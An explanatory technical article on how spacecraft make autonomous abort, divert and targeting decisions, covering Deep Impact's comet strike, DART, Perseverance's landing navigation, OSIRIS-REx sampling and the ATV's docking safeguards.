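# Autonomous abort and targeting decisions in spacecraft landing, sampling and docking

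## Why some decisions must be made on board

Controllers fly most spacecraft by radio. They study the data a spacecraft has sent, decide what it should do next, and send a list of timed commands. This suits a probe coasting between planets, because engineers can predict its path days or weeks ahead. It doesn't work in a few short phases of flight, mostly when a spacecraft is about to touch something, because the situation can change and the time to respond can pass before anyone on Earth has seen the change. For those phases, engineers write the decision into the onboard software beforehand, specifying what to measure, what to compare it with, and what to do in each case.

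Four missions gave the spacecraft different kinds of decisions to make on board. In July 2005, NASA's Deep Impact released a small probe, the impactor, which steered itself into the nucleus of comet Tempel 1 and chose where to strike. The Perseverance rover chose its own landing point in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021. OSIRIS-REx, sent to bring back a sample of the asteroid Bennu, came down to the surface in October 2020 under a rule that allowed it to break off the descent. Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship that first docked with the International Space Station in 2008, carried a second computer to take control from the first if the approach went wrong.

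### Signal delay and the time left to decide

A radio signal travels about 300,000 km per second, and the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. A decision made on the ground takes at least two such delays, one for the data to come down and one for the command to go up, plus the time people need to think.

OSIRIS-REx had the longest delay of the four. NASA put its distance from Earth at the sampling attempt at 334 million km. At 299,792 km per second, a signal would take about 18.5 minutes to travel one way and 37 minutes for the round trip. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) gives the distance more loosely as nearly 2 astronomical units (one is the mean distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km). At exactly 2 units, the round trip would still take 33 minutes. The last onboard check came 5 m above the surface, with the spacecraft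 descending at 10 cm per second, which left 50 seconds for a decision when a round trip to Earth took about 45 times as long.

By the time the 5 m reading reached Earth, the spacecraft had touched Bennu and had been backing away for more than 17 minutes. A command from Earth timed to arrive at the 5 m mark would have had to be based on data 37 minutes old. That data would predate both of the burns that set up the final descent, since the plan placed them within roughly the last 20 minutes of the descent.

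Deep Impact met its comet 133.6 million km from Earth, according to NASA's press kit, *Deep Impact Comet Encounter* (2005), so a signal took 7 minutes 26 seconds to travel one way. *Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* (Kubitschek, 2005) reports that the impactor made its last course correction 12.5 minutes before impact, using an image taken only three and a half minutes earlier. That image could not have reached Earth before the correction was made. For Perseverance, the one-way delay was 11 minutes 22 seconds, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). The descent from the top of the atmosphere took only about seven minutes, so the rover was already on the ground when the signal marking atmospheric entry reached Earth.

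Delay alone does not force a decision on board. The Galileo and Cassini probes, at Jupiter and Saturn, could run stored commands for up to 14 days between contacts because orbital motion is predictable. Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe (2021), in *Autonomy for Space Robots*, hold that a mission strictly requires autonomy only when the spacecraft or its surroundings change unpredictably and the response has to come before the next exchange with the ground. For Deep Impact, the unknown was the shape of the comet's nucleus, which nobody had seen in advance. Ninety minutes before impact, the nucleus spanned only about 12 pixels in the impactor's camera, far too few for a team on Earth to pick out a good sunlit spot. Perseverance's team had seen the cliffs and dunes in images from orbit before launch, but could not predict exactly where above them the descent would bring the vehicle.

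### What the spacecraft may do

An abort breaks off a planned operation and moves the spacecraft to a state that its designers have judged safe. The OSIRIS-REx team called its own version a wave-off: before touching anything, the spacecraft fires the burn that would normally carry it away after contact. In a divert the landing goes ahead, but at a different point. (Engineers also use "divert" for other burns, such as the one that moved Deep Impact's main craft out of the comet's way.)

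| Case | One-way signal delay | Length of autonomous phase | Permitted actions | Second attempt possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Impact's impactor | 7 min 26 s | Last 2 hours | Compute and make up to three burns; move the aim point to a better-lit spot | No |
| Perseverance | 11 min 22 s | About 7 minutes | Divert to the safest reachable point; land without matching images to the map if that system failed | No |
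| OSIRIS-REx | 18.5 min | 4.5 hours, the last 50 seconds of descent after the final check | Correct two burns; wave off; touch the surface and back away | Yes, with gas for three samplings |
| ATV | About a quarter of a second by relay satellite; negligible for the crew | Final approach, with people watching throughout | Hold, retreat, escape, or make a collision avoidance manoeuvre (an emergency burn away from the station) | Yes |

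The last column explains much of the one before it. An abort would have been useless to Perseverance, because a vehicle falling through an atmosphere has no safe state to go back to. Its designers could still make sure that the new system did not make matters worse, and Johnson (2021), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, notes that the vehicle could land without it. OSIRIS-REx could back away and try again, but a touch would probably disturb the surface features that the spacecraft steered by, so after a poor sample the next attempt would have to go to the backup site.

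A trajectory is passively safe when the spacecraft will avoid a collision even if its engine never fires again, so no abort burn is needed. Deep Impact's main craft was on such a trajectory after it slowed and shifted its course a day before the encounter, and it would pass the nucleus at about 500 km without another burn. OSIRIS-REx, by contrast, would reach the surface from its last 5 m unless its thrusters fired, so a wave-off required working thrusters as well as a correct decision.

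At the International Space Station, by contrast, people can intervene. A command sent through a relay satellite in high orbit travels perhaps 75,000 km and arrives in about a quarter of a second. *Final approach of ATV towards ISS* (2006), from the European Space Agency (ESA), says that both the control centre in Toulouse and the station's crew can order a collision avoidance manoeuvre. Yet ESA also describes the crew as a last resort. Someone has to notice that a 20.7-tonne ship is off course, check that the display is right and send the command, and the thrusters then need time to turn the ship back. There is enough time for this when the ship is far away, but there may not be in the last metres. That is why, according to ESA's *ATV Jules Verne docked to the ISS*, the ship had to remain safe after two failures without relying on a human to take over.

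### Choosing, refusing and overruling

Deep Impact and Perseverance chose their own targets. Such software ranks candidates and must return an answer even when all of them are poor, because the vehicle will reach the surface regardless. Perseverance's software looked for the safest target that fuel and other constraints still allowed (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*). If Deep Impact's search had found no suitable site, the impactor would have aimed at the centre of brightness, the brightness-weighted middle of the nucleus in the image.

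A wave-off is a decision not to continue, which doesn't require ranking options. OSIRIS-REx's software made a yes-or-no check of the predicted contact point against a hazard map, a stored map of where contact could damage the spacecraft. A needless wave-off wastes an attempt, but failing to wave off when necessary is much worse because it could mean losing the spacecraft.

The ATV carried a second computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, that could overrule the main one. It compared the spacecraft's position and the main computer's performance with stored data, according to SpaceDaily's *New Software Will Safeguard ATV Station Rendezvous*. If it detected a critical failure or an unsafe situation, it cut off the normal control system and commanded the collision avoidance manoeuvre. This task is much narrower than docking. The difficulty is keeping the two computers independent, because a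 fault common to both would defeat the safeguard.

### Estimates, errors and thresholds

All these rules use calculated positions, which may be wrong. The onboard computer calculates the spacecraft's position, velocity and orientation, together called the state estimate, and revises them as new images and sensor readings come in.

The estimate comes with a covariance, a table that records how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors are related. The entry for quantities *i* and *j* is the average of (error in *i*) × (error in *j*), so the diagonal holds each quantity's variance, the square of its standard deviation σ, and the other entries show which errors go together. Position and velocity errors usually go together because a spacecraft moving 1 cm per second faster than estimated will be 60 cm ahead of its estimated position after a minute.

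Uncertainty can also differ greatly by direction. Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott, in *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1*, expected the arrival time to be uncertain by 9 seconds (1σ) a day before impact, or about 93 km along the line of flight at 10.3 km per second. The expected sideways error was only about 2 km. The larger error along the line of flight was tolerable because hitting the nucleus depends mainly on the sideways error.

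Mission teams usually state error limits at 3σ, or three standard deviations. If errors in a single quantity follow the bell curve, 99.7 per cent of cases fall inside that limit. For a point on a surface, where the error has two directions, the 3σ ellipse holds 98.9 per cent. The OSIRIS-REx team planned to use the error in its sample measurement when deciding whether to stow the sample. The team needed 60 g and expected the measurement to be good to ±45 g at 3σ, so one σ was 15 g. A reading of 80 g would be 1.33σ above the requirement, giving just over 90 per cent confidence that the true mass exceeded 60 g, and the team planned to lean towards stowing the sample at that level.

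People would have applied that limit. An onboard threshold, such as the 5 m altitude, is a preset value at which the software changes its action.

Engineers use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how often a rule would go wrong. They simulate the event many times with randomly varied errors and count the outcomes. Mastrodemos and colleagues ran about 100,000 simulated approaches to an elongated, double-lobed comet, their worst case for targeting, and the impactor missed in no more than 0.05 per cent of runs under any of the conditions they tried. With a smoother nucleus, it never missed in about 9,000 runs. That result excludes a miss rate above roughly one in 3,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

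### Scripted autonomy

Mastrodemos and colleagues class their design for Deep Impact as "scripted autonomy", a term they take from a 2003 work by Zimpfer. Engineers wrote and tested the script, a fixed command sequence, on Earth. It ordered an image every 15 seconds and a course correction at each of three set times, but left the size and direction of each burn to the navigation software. The software computed the impactor's orbit from the images, then used the orbit to calculate each burn.

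Those blanks complicated the script, because a burn of unknown size also has an unknown length. The designers therefore used the end of each burn, rather than a set time, to trigger the commands that followed. Before each burn, a short sequence switched off image processing and turned the craft. The thrusters then fired until the accelerometers had measured the required change in velocity, and a second short sequence switched image processing back on. Much else stayed fixed, including the camera exposures. The team wrote alternative sets of commands for a brighter or a darker comet, and people chose which set to fly. OSIRIS-REx worked similarly. Its team sent up all the commands beforehand and then a "go", and the onboard navigation adjusted two of the burns on the way down.

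Software that makes its own plan starts from a goal, such as hitting the sunlit side of a comet in view of a second spacecraft. It would work out for itself how many images to take and when to burn, and would revise the whole plan if a thruster failed. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes NASA's definitions, under which following pre-planned instructions is automation and achieving goals independently of external control is autonomy. Deep Impact's design has elements of both. The paper's phrase for what people hand over, "delegated and bounded authority", fits the design well, though the bounds are unusually tight.

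Tight limits on a spacecraft's actions are very appealing for an event that happens once and cannot be undone, because engineers can list every action the script allows and rehearse each one thousands of times in simulation. Nesnas and colleagues report that mission teams often disable or restrict a spacecraft's general fault protection during critical events, for fear that it will trigger something unexpected.

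Whether future missions should go further is disputed. Sceptics argue that a machine cannot match the range of expertise on the ground, and that signal delays within the solar system are only hours long, so most decisions can wait for people. Nesnas and colleagues call this a reasonable account of past practice. But they reply that it assumes operators can predict what will happen and that the spacecraft has the power and time to wait for them, and that both assumptions weaken once a machine has to dig into or drive across ground that nobody has seen. Experience at the asteroid Bennu supports both sides. Scientists had expected broad, beach-like areas but found boulders everywhere, with the largest clear patches only 4 m in radius, so the original sampling plan would not work. However, engineers had nearly two years between arrival and the sampling attempt to devise the hazard check and send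 it up as a software patch.

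## How Deep Impact chose where to strike the comet

Deep Impact's scientists wanted to study material from inside a comet because repeated passes by the Sun have changed it less than the surface. They planned to blast out a crater with an impactor weighing about 370 kg and photograph the crater from the main spacecraft, or flyby craft, as it flew past. To get useful photographs, they needed the impactor to strike a sunlit place that the flyby craft could watch for the next 800 seconds.

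Navigators on Earth did most of the aiming. Their last burn came 30 hours before impact, while the impactor and flyby spacecraft were still joined. *How We Hit That Sucker* (Owen, 2006) reports that whatever assumptions the navigation team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried, its estimates of the arrival point fell within a box 2 km wide and 4 km high. Kubitschek puts the actual error at about 2.2 km, within the 30 km the mission allowed. But telescopes had suggested that the nucleus measured about 14 by 4 km, so an error of 2.2 km across its narrow dimension could still make the impactor miss.

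### From images to a predicted miss

Two hours before impact, AutoNav, software first developed for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, took over the impactor's navigation. From each image it first subtracted a dark frame, which records the camera's own background signal. It then discarded every pixel dimmer than 35 per cent of the peak, to remove light from the coma, the cloud of gas and dust around the nucleus. Mastrodemos and colleagues put the brightest likely jet of dust at a sixth of the nucleus's peak brightness, so the cutoff was about twice as high as the worst case required. A higher cutoff would have removed more of the nucleus, shifting the centre of brightness towards the sunlit edge and making it less steady from one image to the next.

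AutoNav calculated the centre of brightness by averaging the row and column numbers of the remaining pixels, weighted by their brightness. It could do this within a box of 400 by 400 pixels around the expected position of the nucleus, or search the whole image for the largest bright patch. The whole-image search worked even if the expected position was wrong. But if shadow split the nucleus into two patches of similar size, a slight change in the light could make AutoNav switch between them, and the calculated centre would jump.

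A single image gives only the direction to the nucleus, so every minute AutoNav fitted an orbit to the 80 images from the last 20 minutes. For each image, it used its current state estimate to predict where the nucleus should appear, and compared that with where it actually appeared. It then adjusted its estimates of the impactor's position and velocity, and two numbers for slow drift in the camera's pointing, to minimize the sum of the squared differences.

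Random errors largely cancel out over 80 images, but the effect of the comet's rotation does not. Rotation can move the centre of brightness steadily in one direction, which looks the same as sideways motion of the impactor. In simulations of a nucleus that took 40 hours or more to rotate once, Mastrodemos and colleagues found that windows of 10 to 35 minutes worked about equally well and longer ones did worse.

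The impactor also had no good way to measure its distance from the comet, since it was flying almost straight at it. The flyby craft was passing to one side and saw the nucleus from a changing angle, so it could work out the distance and radio a corrected impact time to the impactor. The plan was to do this about five and three minutes before impact, too late to help with steering. An error in the arrival time spoils the aim because the change in velocity from a burn then has more or less time to move the impactor than intended. With a 30-second error, a large final burn of 13.5 m per second would put the impactor about 400 m off. The predicted time turned out to be right to about a second, so this hardly mattered.

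From the fitted orbit, AutoNav calculated where the impactor would be at the time of impact if it never fired its thrusters again. Engineers call the distance between that point and the target the zero-effort miss. Dividing it by the time remaining gives the sideways change in velocity needed to remove it:

change in velocity = predicted miss ÷ time to go

Correcting a miss of 6 km, predicted 100 minutes (6,000 seconds) ahead, takes a burn of 1 m per second. Many interceptors steer by proportional navigation instead, turning continuously in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. Mastrodemos and colleagues preferred a few separate burns based on a calculated orbit, because that approach needs fewer images and is less affected by random errors in them. The camera also takes its best images when the thrusters are off.

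The timing of the burns was a compromise. An early burn needs little propellant, but the nucleus is only a few pixels wide at that stage. A late burn can use a much better image, and its errors have less time to grow. An error of 10 cm per second shifts the strike by 600 m if it happens 100 minutes before impact, but by only 45 m at 7.5 minutes. However, the same correction takes more propellant when made late, and the impactor carried only enough to change its velocity by about 25 m per second in total. Dust particles close to the nucleus could also knock the impactor out of its proper orientation, so the designers required the last burn to end at least 6 minutes before impact, about 3,600 km out. Even with all its propellant left at that point, the impactor could have moved its aim by no more than 9 km.

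### Scene analysis

For the first two burns, AutoNav aimed at the centre of brightness. This was accurate enough to hit the nucleus, but less reliable for hitting a sunlit part of it, because the Sun was shining from one side and the centre of brightness of an irregular body can lie in a shadowed hollow between two bright areas. For the most rugged simulated comet, aiming there gave a sunlit impact in only 65 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent when AutoNav used a routine called scene analysis to pick the target for the last burn.

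Scene analysis took one image and treated every pixel on the nucleus as a possible target. Using the brightness cutoff, the software scanned inwards from the edges of the image to find the outline of the nucleus, then labelled each pixel inside it as bright or dark. Around each candidate pixel it drew a circle with a radius equal to the 3σ targeting error, which engineers had worked out beforehand by Monte Carlo simulation. The impactor might land anywhere in that circle, so the software judged the whole circle.

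A candidate qualified only if enough of its circle, typically 95 per cent, lay on the nucleus. In the image that AutoNav used in flight, taken from about 9,600 km, one pixel covered a little under 100 m. A hypothetical circle with a radius of 5 pixels would contain about 80 pixels, of which at most four could be empty space. This test guarded against missing the comet but did not check whether the ground was sunlit.

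The software used lighting to rank the candidates that had qualified, choosing the one with the most bright pixels in its circle. It broke ties by choosing the candidate with the fewest pixels off the nucleus and, if some were still tied, the one nearest the side where the flyby craft would make its closest approach. Ties are likely on a broad sunlit face, because every circle wholly inside it gets the same score, so the last criterion, the view from the flyby craft, could determine the target.

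According to NASA engineers Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek, the original method searched only for sunlight and produced more sunlit impacts. Mastrodemos added the preference for the flyby craft's side after finding that this method could pick ground the craft would lose sight of as it passed beneath the nucleus. The craft would be near its closest approach then and would get its sharpest pictures of the crater.

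Scene analysis produced an offset, the distance and direction from the centre of brightness to the chosen site. AutoNav added this offset to the target of the last burn. It had no model of the comet's shape or the direction of its axis, so it chose the site entirely from the pattern of light and dark in the image.

### No way to call it off

If no candidate site qualified, scene analysis returned no offset and the last burn aimed at the centre of brightness, as the earlier burns had. That burn would still have corrected any remaining course error, but without the search for a sunlit and visible site, the impactor might have struck in shadow.

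The impactor had no abort option, and steering away from the comet would have gained nothing, because its battery was meant for one day of flight. This also changed what the team wanted from fault protection, the software that reacts when equipment fails. Normally, a serious fault puts a spacecraft into a safe mode, in which it stops work and waits for instructions. NASA's engineers, describing mainly the flyby craft, report that they disabled this response two hours before impact because the spacecraft could not have recovered in time. Seven minutes before impact, they also disabled the other system-level responses, leaving only basic hardware protection and computer restarts.

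After an interruption, the stored command sequence could resume from its last marked point. If the time allowed for the interrupted step had run out, the sequence would move on to the next step. Kubitschek's diagram of the impactor's commands also has these marked points. The designers had focused on getting the spacecraft back to its task quickly.

### The three burns in flight

The burns did not all take place at the times given in the 2005 design paper by Mastrodemos and colleagues. The table compares that plan with the flight as Kubitschek reports it. The last column shows roughly how far each burn moved the point of arrival, calculated by multiplying the change in velocity by the time remaining.

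| Burn | Planned time before impact | Flown time before impact | Target | Change in velocity | Shift in aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 min | 90 min | Centre of brightness | 1.27 m/s | 6.9 km |
| Second | 35 min | 35 min | Centre of brightness | 2.26 m/s | 4.7 km |
| Third | 7.5 min | 12.5 min | Site chosen by scene analysis | 2.29 m/s | 1.7 km |

Together the burns used 5.82 m per second, less than a quarter of what was available. Moving the last burn five minutes earlier saved propellant, since a shift of 1.7 km at 7.5 minutes before impact would have taken 3.8 m per second. It also left 6.5 minutes between that burn and the dust limit, rather than 1.5. But AutoNav had to choose its site from farther away, using an image taken 16 minutes before impact instead of the planned 11.

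The first burn lasted 21.5 seconds, according to Space.com's *Bullseye*, and deputy project manager Kuyer Patel said that when it worked, confidence "just went sky high". JPL's *A Cyber-Astronaut's Final Moves* (2005) shows where the impactor would have gone without any burns and after each one. With no burns, it would have passed the nucleus on the upper left. With only the first, it would still have missed, passing below. The second burn put it on course to hit, and the third moved the point of impact to its final place.

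The sizes of the burns suggest that the first one overshot. The impactor's aim started about 2.2 km off, and the first burn moved it by 6.9 km. If the direction was roughly right, that left the aim 4.7 km off on the other side, which is the distance the second burn then corrected. Mastrodemos and colleagues had expected the second burn to need only about 11 cm per second, but it was 20 times that size.

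Poor thrusting is an unlikely explanation. The designers expected an error of about 4 cm per second in a burn of 1 m per second, which would take the impactor only 0.2 km off course in 90 minutes. More probably, the orbit that AutoNav had calculated was wrong, and an error in the impactor's estimate of its own orientation could account for that. From the distance of the first burn, 4.7 km spans an angle of about 80 microradians, or 8 pixels. (One microradian is the angle that a metre spans at 1,000 km.) The design allowed an orientation error of up to 225 microradians at 3σ, so an error of 80 would not have been unusual.

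This would also explain why later burns could correct the course. An error of 80 microradians amounts to only 1.7 km at the distance of the second burn, and to 0.8 km at the distance where AutoNav took its image for scene analysis. *The Challenges of Deep Impact Autonomous Navigation* (Kubitschek, Mastrodemos and colleagues, 2007) lists precise orientation data among the reasons the encounter succeeded.

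The comet's rotation is a less likely cause. The nucleus turned once in about 42 hours, so a point 3 km from its axis moved at roughly 0.12 m per second, or 0.7 km in 90 minutes. However, shifting shadows can make the centre of brightness move faster than the ground beneath it, so rotation may have contributed.

The designers included the second burn in case the third failed. JPL's reconstruction shows that the impactor would still have hit the comet without the third burn, though at a different place.

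The impactor struck sunlit ground at 05:44:34 UTC on 4 July 2005. Its last image, taken 3.7 seconds earlier, showed details about 40 cm across. The impactor had not sent its chosen site to the flyby craft, which ran its own scene analysis four minutes before impact. Kubitschek and colleagues report that the two craft independently chose the same place. The flash appeared within 31 pixels of the centre of the flyby craft's sharpest camera, or about half a kilometre at the comet. That distance includes every source of error in both spacecraft. Owen reports that the impact threw up so much debris that the cloud hid the crater from the cameras.

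### DART and the choice between two asteroids

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) had a much smaller target: Dimorphos, a moon about 150 m across that orbits Didymos, an asteroid about 760 m across. The spacecraft approached the pair in September 2022. It was meant to hit Dimorphos hard enough to change its orbit, which telescopes on Earth could then measure.

Data processing time limited DART's ground navigators more than signal delay did. DART was about 10 million km from Earth, so a message took only around half a minute. But Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)*, explain that navigators on the ground usually need a few hours to process their data, and Didymos's moon became visible as a separate object only in the last couple of hours. The ground team therefore aimed for Didymos. It commanded its last burn a day before impact,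 after which the 3σ error ellipse lay entirely inside the larger asteroid. Unless the software found the moon, DART was almost certain to hit the wrong body, whereas Deep Impact's fallback would still have hit its comet.

*Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) reports that the onboard system, SMART Nav, took control 4 hours and 5 minutes before impact. As planned, it steered towards Didymos until it could reliably detect its moon, Dimorphos. It first detected the moon 73 minutes before impact and began steering towards it at 50 minutes. The ground team had aimed so accurately that the software had done very little for about three hours before that. Its main burn came when the moon's brightness passed a set threshold, and changed the velocity by about 45 cm per second. Over 50 minutes, that moves the point of arrival by about 1.35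 km.

SMART Nav also had more freedom over when to fire than AutoNav, whose burns came at scripted times. According to Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, it took into account the predicted miss, the uncertainty in that prediction, the remaining propellant and the time left before ordering a burn. It worked from one image per second, and its method derived from the proportional navigation that Deep Impact's designers had rejected. The spacecraft carried out SMART Nav's burns exactly as it would have carried out burns ordered from the ground.

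Orientation errors were also a risk for DART. In-flight tests showed that the angle between its camera and its star tracker, the sensor that finds the spacecraft's orientation from the stars, changed as the structure warmed and cooled. Part of the change repeated every 30 minutes, in step with a heater on a nearby panel. The team found this by processing more than 100,000 images, and fixed it by making the heater switch on and off much faster. The team also rehearsed DART's search for its target moon by running the software as Jupiter's moon Europa came out from behind the planet.

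SMART Nav stopped steering 2.5 minutes before impact so that the spacecraft could settle and take sharp final pictures. DART hit Dimorphos at 6.14 km per second, 25 m from the centre of the moon and, according to Richman and colleagues, within 2 m of the centre of its sunlit part. Most of the 25 m therefore came from the offset between the centre of the sunlit part and the centre of the whole moon. The same kind of offset had made the centre of brightness a doubtful target at Tempel 1, but it hardly mattered on a moon this small. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that the collision had shortened the moon's roughly 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, with a 3σ uncertainty of one minute.

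## How Perseverance chose where to land

Perseverance used the photographs it took on its way down only to work out where it was, whereas Deep Impact and DART picked their targets from images they had just taken. Engineers had already used pictures from orbit to decide which parts of Jezero Crater were safe, and had stored the results on Perseverance as a map.

Perseverance used two new systems to choose where to land. The Lander Vision System found the vehicle's position by matching camera images with a stored map of the ground, a method called terrain-relative navigation. Safe Target Selection then picked a safe point within reach. A landing system inherited from the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, flew the vehicle there.

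Earlier Mars landers could not choose a point within their landing ellipse, the area where they were likely to come down. In the interview *Andrew Johnson* (Zierler, 2023), Johnson, who led the development of Perseverance's vision system, said the ellipse was 100 km long for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers and about 15 km for Curiosity. *Powered Descent Decision Making* (Tomita, Elango and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners of early landers required roughly 95 to 99 per cent of the ellipse to be free of obstacles. Jezero was too rough to meet that requirement. JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019) put the odds of landing successfully at a good location there at about 85 per cent without the vision system and 99 per cent with it.

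### Finding the position

Navigators on Earth worked out the spacecraft's position just before it entered the atmosphere. From then on, a navigation filter based on Curiosity's kept track of it by adding up the accelerations and rotations that the inertial sensors measured, as *The Mars 2020 Perseverance Navigation Filter* explains. Small errors built up. Johnson's team designed the vision system to start as high as 4,200 m above the ground and to remove a position error of 3.2 km. Safe Target Selection could move the landing point by no more than 600 m, so a map of safe places would have been useless with a 3.2 km error.

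The camera took about one picture a second while the vehicle hung from its parachute. Using the estimated altitude and orientation, the software redrew each picture as a view from straight above, at the same scale and orientation as the map. It then cut out small squares, called templates, and compared each one with the map at every possible offset (u, v):

match score at (u, v) = sum over all pixels of template(x, y) × map(x + u, y + v)

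The software evened out differences in brightness and contrast beforehand, so the score was highest where the light and dark patches lined up. It searched first on a large scale and then on a small one. The figures in the table come from JPL's description of the system, with ground distances calculated from the map resolution.

| | Coarse matching | Fine matching |
|---|---|---|
| Map resolution | 12 m per pixel | 6 m per pixel |
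| Landmarks | 15 across 3 images | Up to 150 per image |
| Template | 128 × 128 pixels (1.5 km wide) | 15 × 15 pixels (90 m wide) |
| Area searched for each landmark | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels (12 km wide) | 100 × 100 pixels (600 m wide) |

The coarse search covered about 6 km in every direction, comfortably more than the 3.2 km error. It needed large templates because a patch of ground 90 m wide could have many lookalikes in an area that size. Comparing a large template directly at all of its roughly 800,000 possible positions would take about 13 billion multiplications, so the software used Fourier transforms, which give the same scores with far less arithmetic. Fine templates each need fewer than 2 million multiplications, so the software could compare them directly.

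After three images, the software fitted a single solution to all 15 coarse landmarks. During fine matching it used a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the vehicle's state from the inertial sensors and corrects the prediction whenever a new measurement arrives. For a single quantity, the correction is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is uncertain by 30 m (1σ) and a landmark gives the position to within 10 m. K is then 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.9, and the filter moves its estimate nine-tenths of the way to the measurement. The real filter had to estimate position, velocity and orientation together, because a slight tilt of the camera can look much like a sideways shift of the vehicle in a single picture.

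The design called for a position error of at most 40 m, at the 99th percentile, ten seconds after the system started.

### Rejecting bad matches

Some matches will be wrong, because one dune can look much like another. The software therefore tested for outliers after both coarse and fine matching. All the correct matches in an image fit the same spacecraft position and orientation, so a match that disagrees badly with the rest is probably false.

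The software also needed at least five matches in each of the three coarse images and 20 in each fine image, according to JPL's 2019 account. It did not use an image with fewer matches to update the position.

Johnson had learned the value of spare landmarks from the Spirit and Opportunity landings in 2004. Those vehicles used a simpler camera system to measure their sideways speed, and their computers could track only four features. At each landing, the software rejected one of the four as unreliable. Johnson told Zierler that the system would not have worked if it had lost one more. For Perseverance, the team wanted around 100 landmarks and built a separate computer to process them.

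Wrong matches can still agree with one another, particularly if the light has changed how the whole scene looks. The team set design limits to keep the system away from the worst conditions. The Sun had to be between 25° and 55° above the horizon, so that shadows would resemble those on the map, and the ground could not vary in height by more than 150 m. The vehicle could not tilt by more than 45° or turn faster than 50° per second. Because bland terrain was also a problem, the designers required an "appearance entropy", a measure of how varied the brightness is, above 4. If they measured it in bits, as is usual, 4 corresponds to 16 equally common shades of grey. Dust was harder to plan around, and *Post-flight Analysis of Atmospheric Properties from Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* notes that the system was sensitive to the amount of dust in the air.

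The system also reported on its solution as a whole. On landing day, Johnson was waiting for its message "LVS Valid" (Tobin, 2021, *CMU Robotics Alumnus Leads Development of Critical Landing Technology*).

### Picking the target

Each new position went to Safe Target Selection, which calculated where the vehicle was going to land. It used a stored map of safe targets to work out which ones the vehicle could reach with the fuel on board. It then passed a single target to the older powered descent system (Dutta, Way and colleagues, 2021, *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction*). Engineers had kept that system's design and tuned its parameters for the new task (Way, Brugarolas and colleagues, 2021, *Reconstructed Flight Performance of the Powered Descent Guidance and Control System*).

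Published accounts differ slightly on how the software chose a landing point. According to JPL's 2019 account, it first checked the predicted landing point and ordered a divert only if that point was too dangerous. Zheng and colleagues, writing after the landing, say it searched for the safest target within reach, so it could divert the vehicle even from acceptable ground. Their account is probably more reliable, since they include the engineers who built the vision system. In both accounts, the team had assessed the terrain before launch, and the onboard computer only looked up the results.

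Perseverance's designers required it to touch down within 60 m of its chosen target, an area of about 11,000 square metres. As at Tempel 1, a good target therefore needed a fair amount of good ground around it.

The vision system ran for only about 25 seconds. It stopped at 2,000 m, or earlier if the vehicle had already dropped its backshell (the upper part of the capsule, attached to the parachute). The vehicle then flew to the target on its rockets.

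The change of target was a divert, not an abort. The vision system was designed for descent speeds of 60 to 115 m per second, at which a vehicle 4,200 m up would reach the ground in at most 70 seconds. The rockets had enough fuel for a soft landing and a sideways move of a few hundred metres, but far too little to return to space.

### Landing without the vision system

In March 2021, Johnson summarized the design by saying that its simple interface "does no harm" to the landing system inherited from Curiosity, which could still land the vehicle on its own. The older system measured height and speed by radar. The new one could estimate both from its images, but Johnson told Zierler that Perseverance did not need those estimates to land. A failure of the cameras or the image matching would therefore have affected where the rover landed, but not its speed at touchdown.

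Johnson mentioned two things the vehicle could do first, which were to try again to find its position and to switch to another computer. The design figures left some room for a second attempt, since reaching full accuracy took ten seconds and about 25 were available. If all attempts failed, the rover would have landed wherever the descent took it, and JPL put the odds of a safe landing in that case at 85 per cent instead of 99.

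It is harder to guarantee that the system "does no harm" when it returns a wrong position and treats it as valid. Safe Target Selection would then aim for a point that was safe on the map, but the vehicle would land somewhere else, which might not be safe. If the error were random, the odds of a safe landing would be roughly the same as without the system. So the outlier tests mattered mainly for keeping the benefit of the new system, while the radar protected the landing itself.

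### Five metres from the target

The team expected Perseverance to land in the middle of its ellipse, on flat ground near the cliffs of an ancient river delta. But Johnson explained in Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system* that the wind blew it southeast during the parachute descent. The software picked the safest site the rover could reach with the remaining fuel, which was "quite a ways from the intended target".

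The rover touched down about 5 m from the site the software had picked. In *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021) had used data gathered during the flight to Mars to predict an error of 33 m. Their analysis after the landing put the error at 8.53 m or better, and images of the rover on the ground put it at about 5 m. These distances are measured from the target chosen during the descent, so they show how well the vehicle found its position and flew to that target, not whether the target was the best one available.

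JPL argues that the error could be this small only because several things were accurate at once, including the map, the sensor alignment and the navigation from the last position fix to the ground. Two large errors could also have cancelled out by chance, but Chen and colleagues' analysis makes that less likely, because it estimated the contributions separately and still came out below 9 m.

The result is good evidence that Perseverance's system was accurate, and very probably more accurate than required. If the 60 m limit applied to 99 per cent of landings, and errors followed a bell curve in both horizontal directions, a system that only just met the requirement would land within 5 m of its target about 3 per cent of the time.

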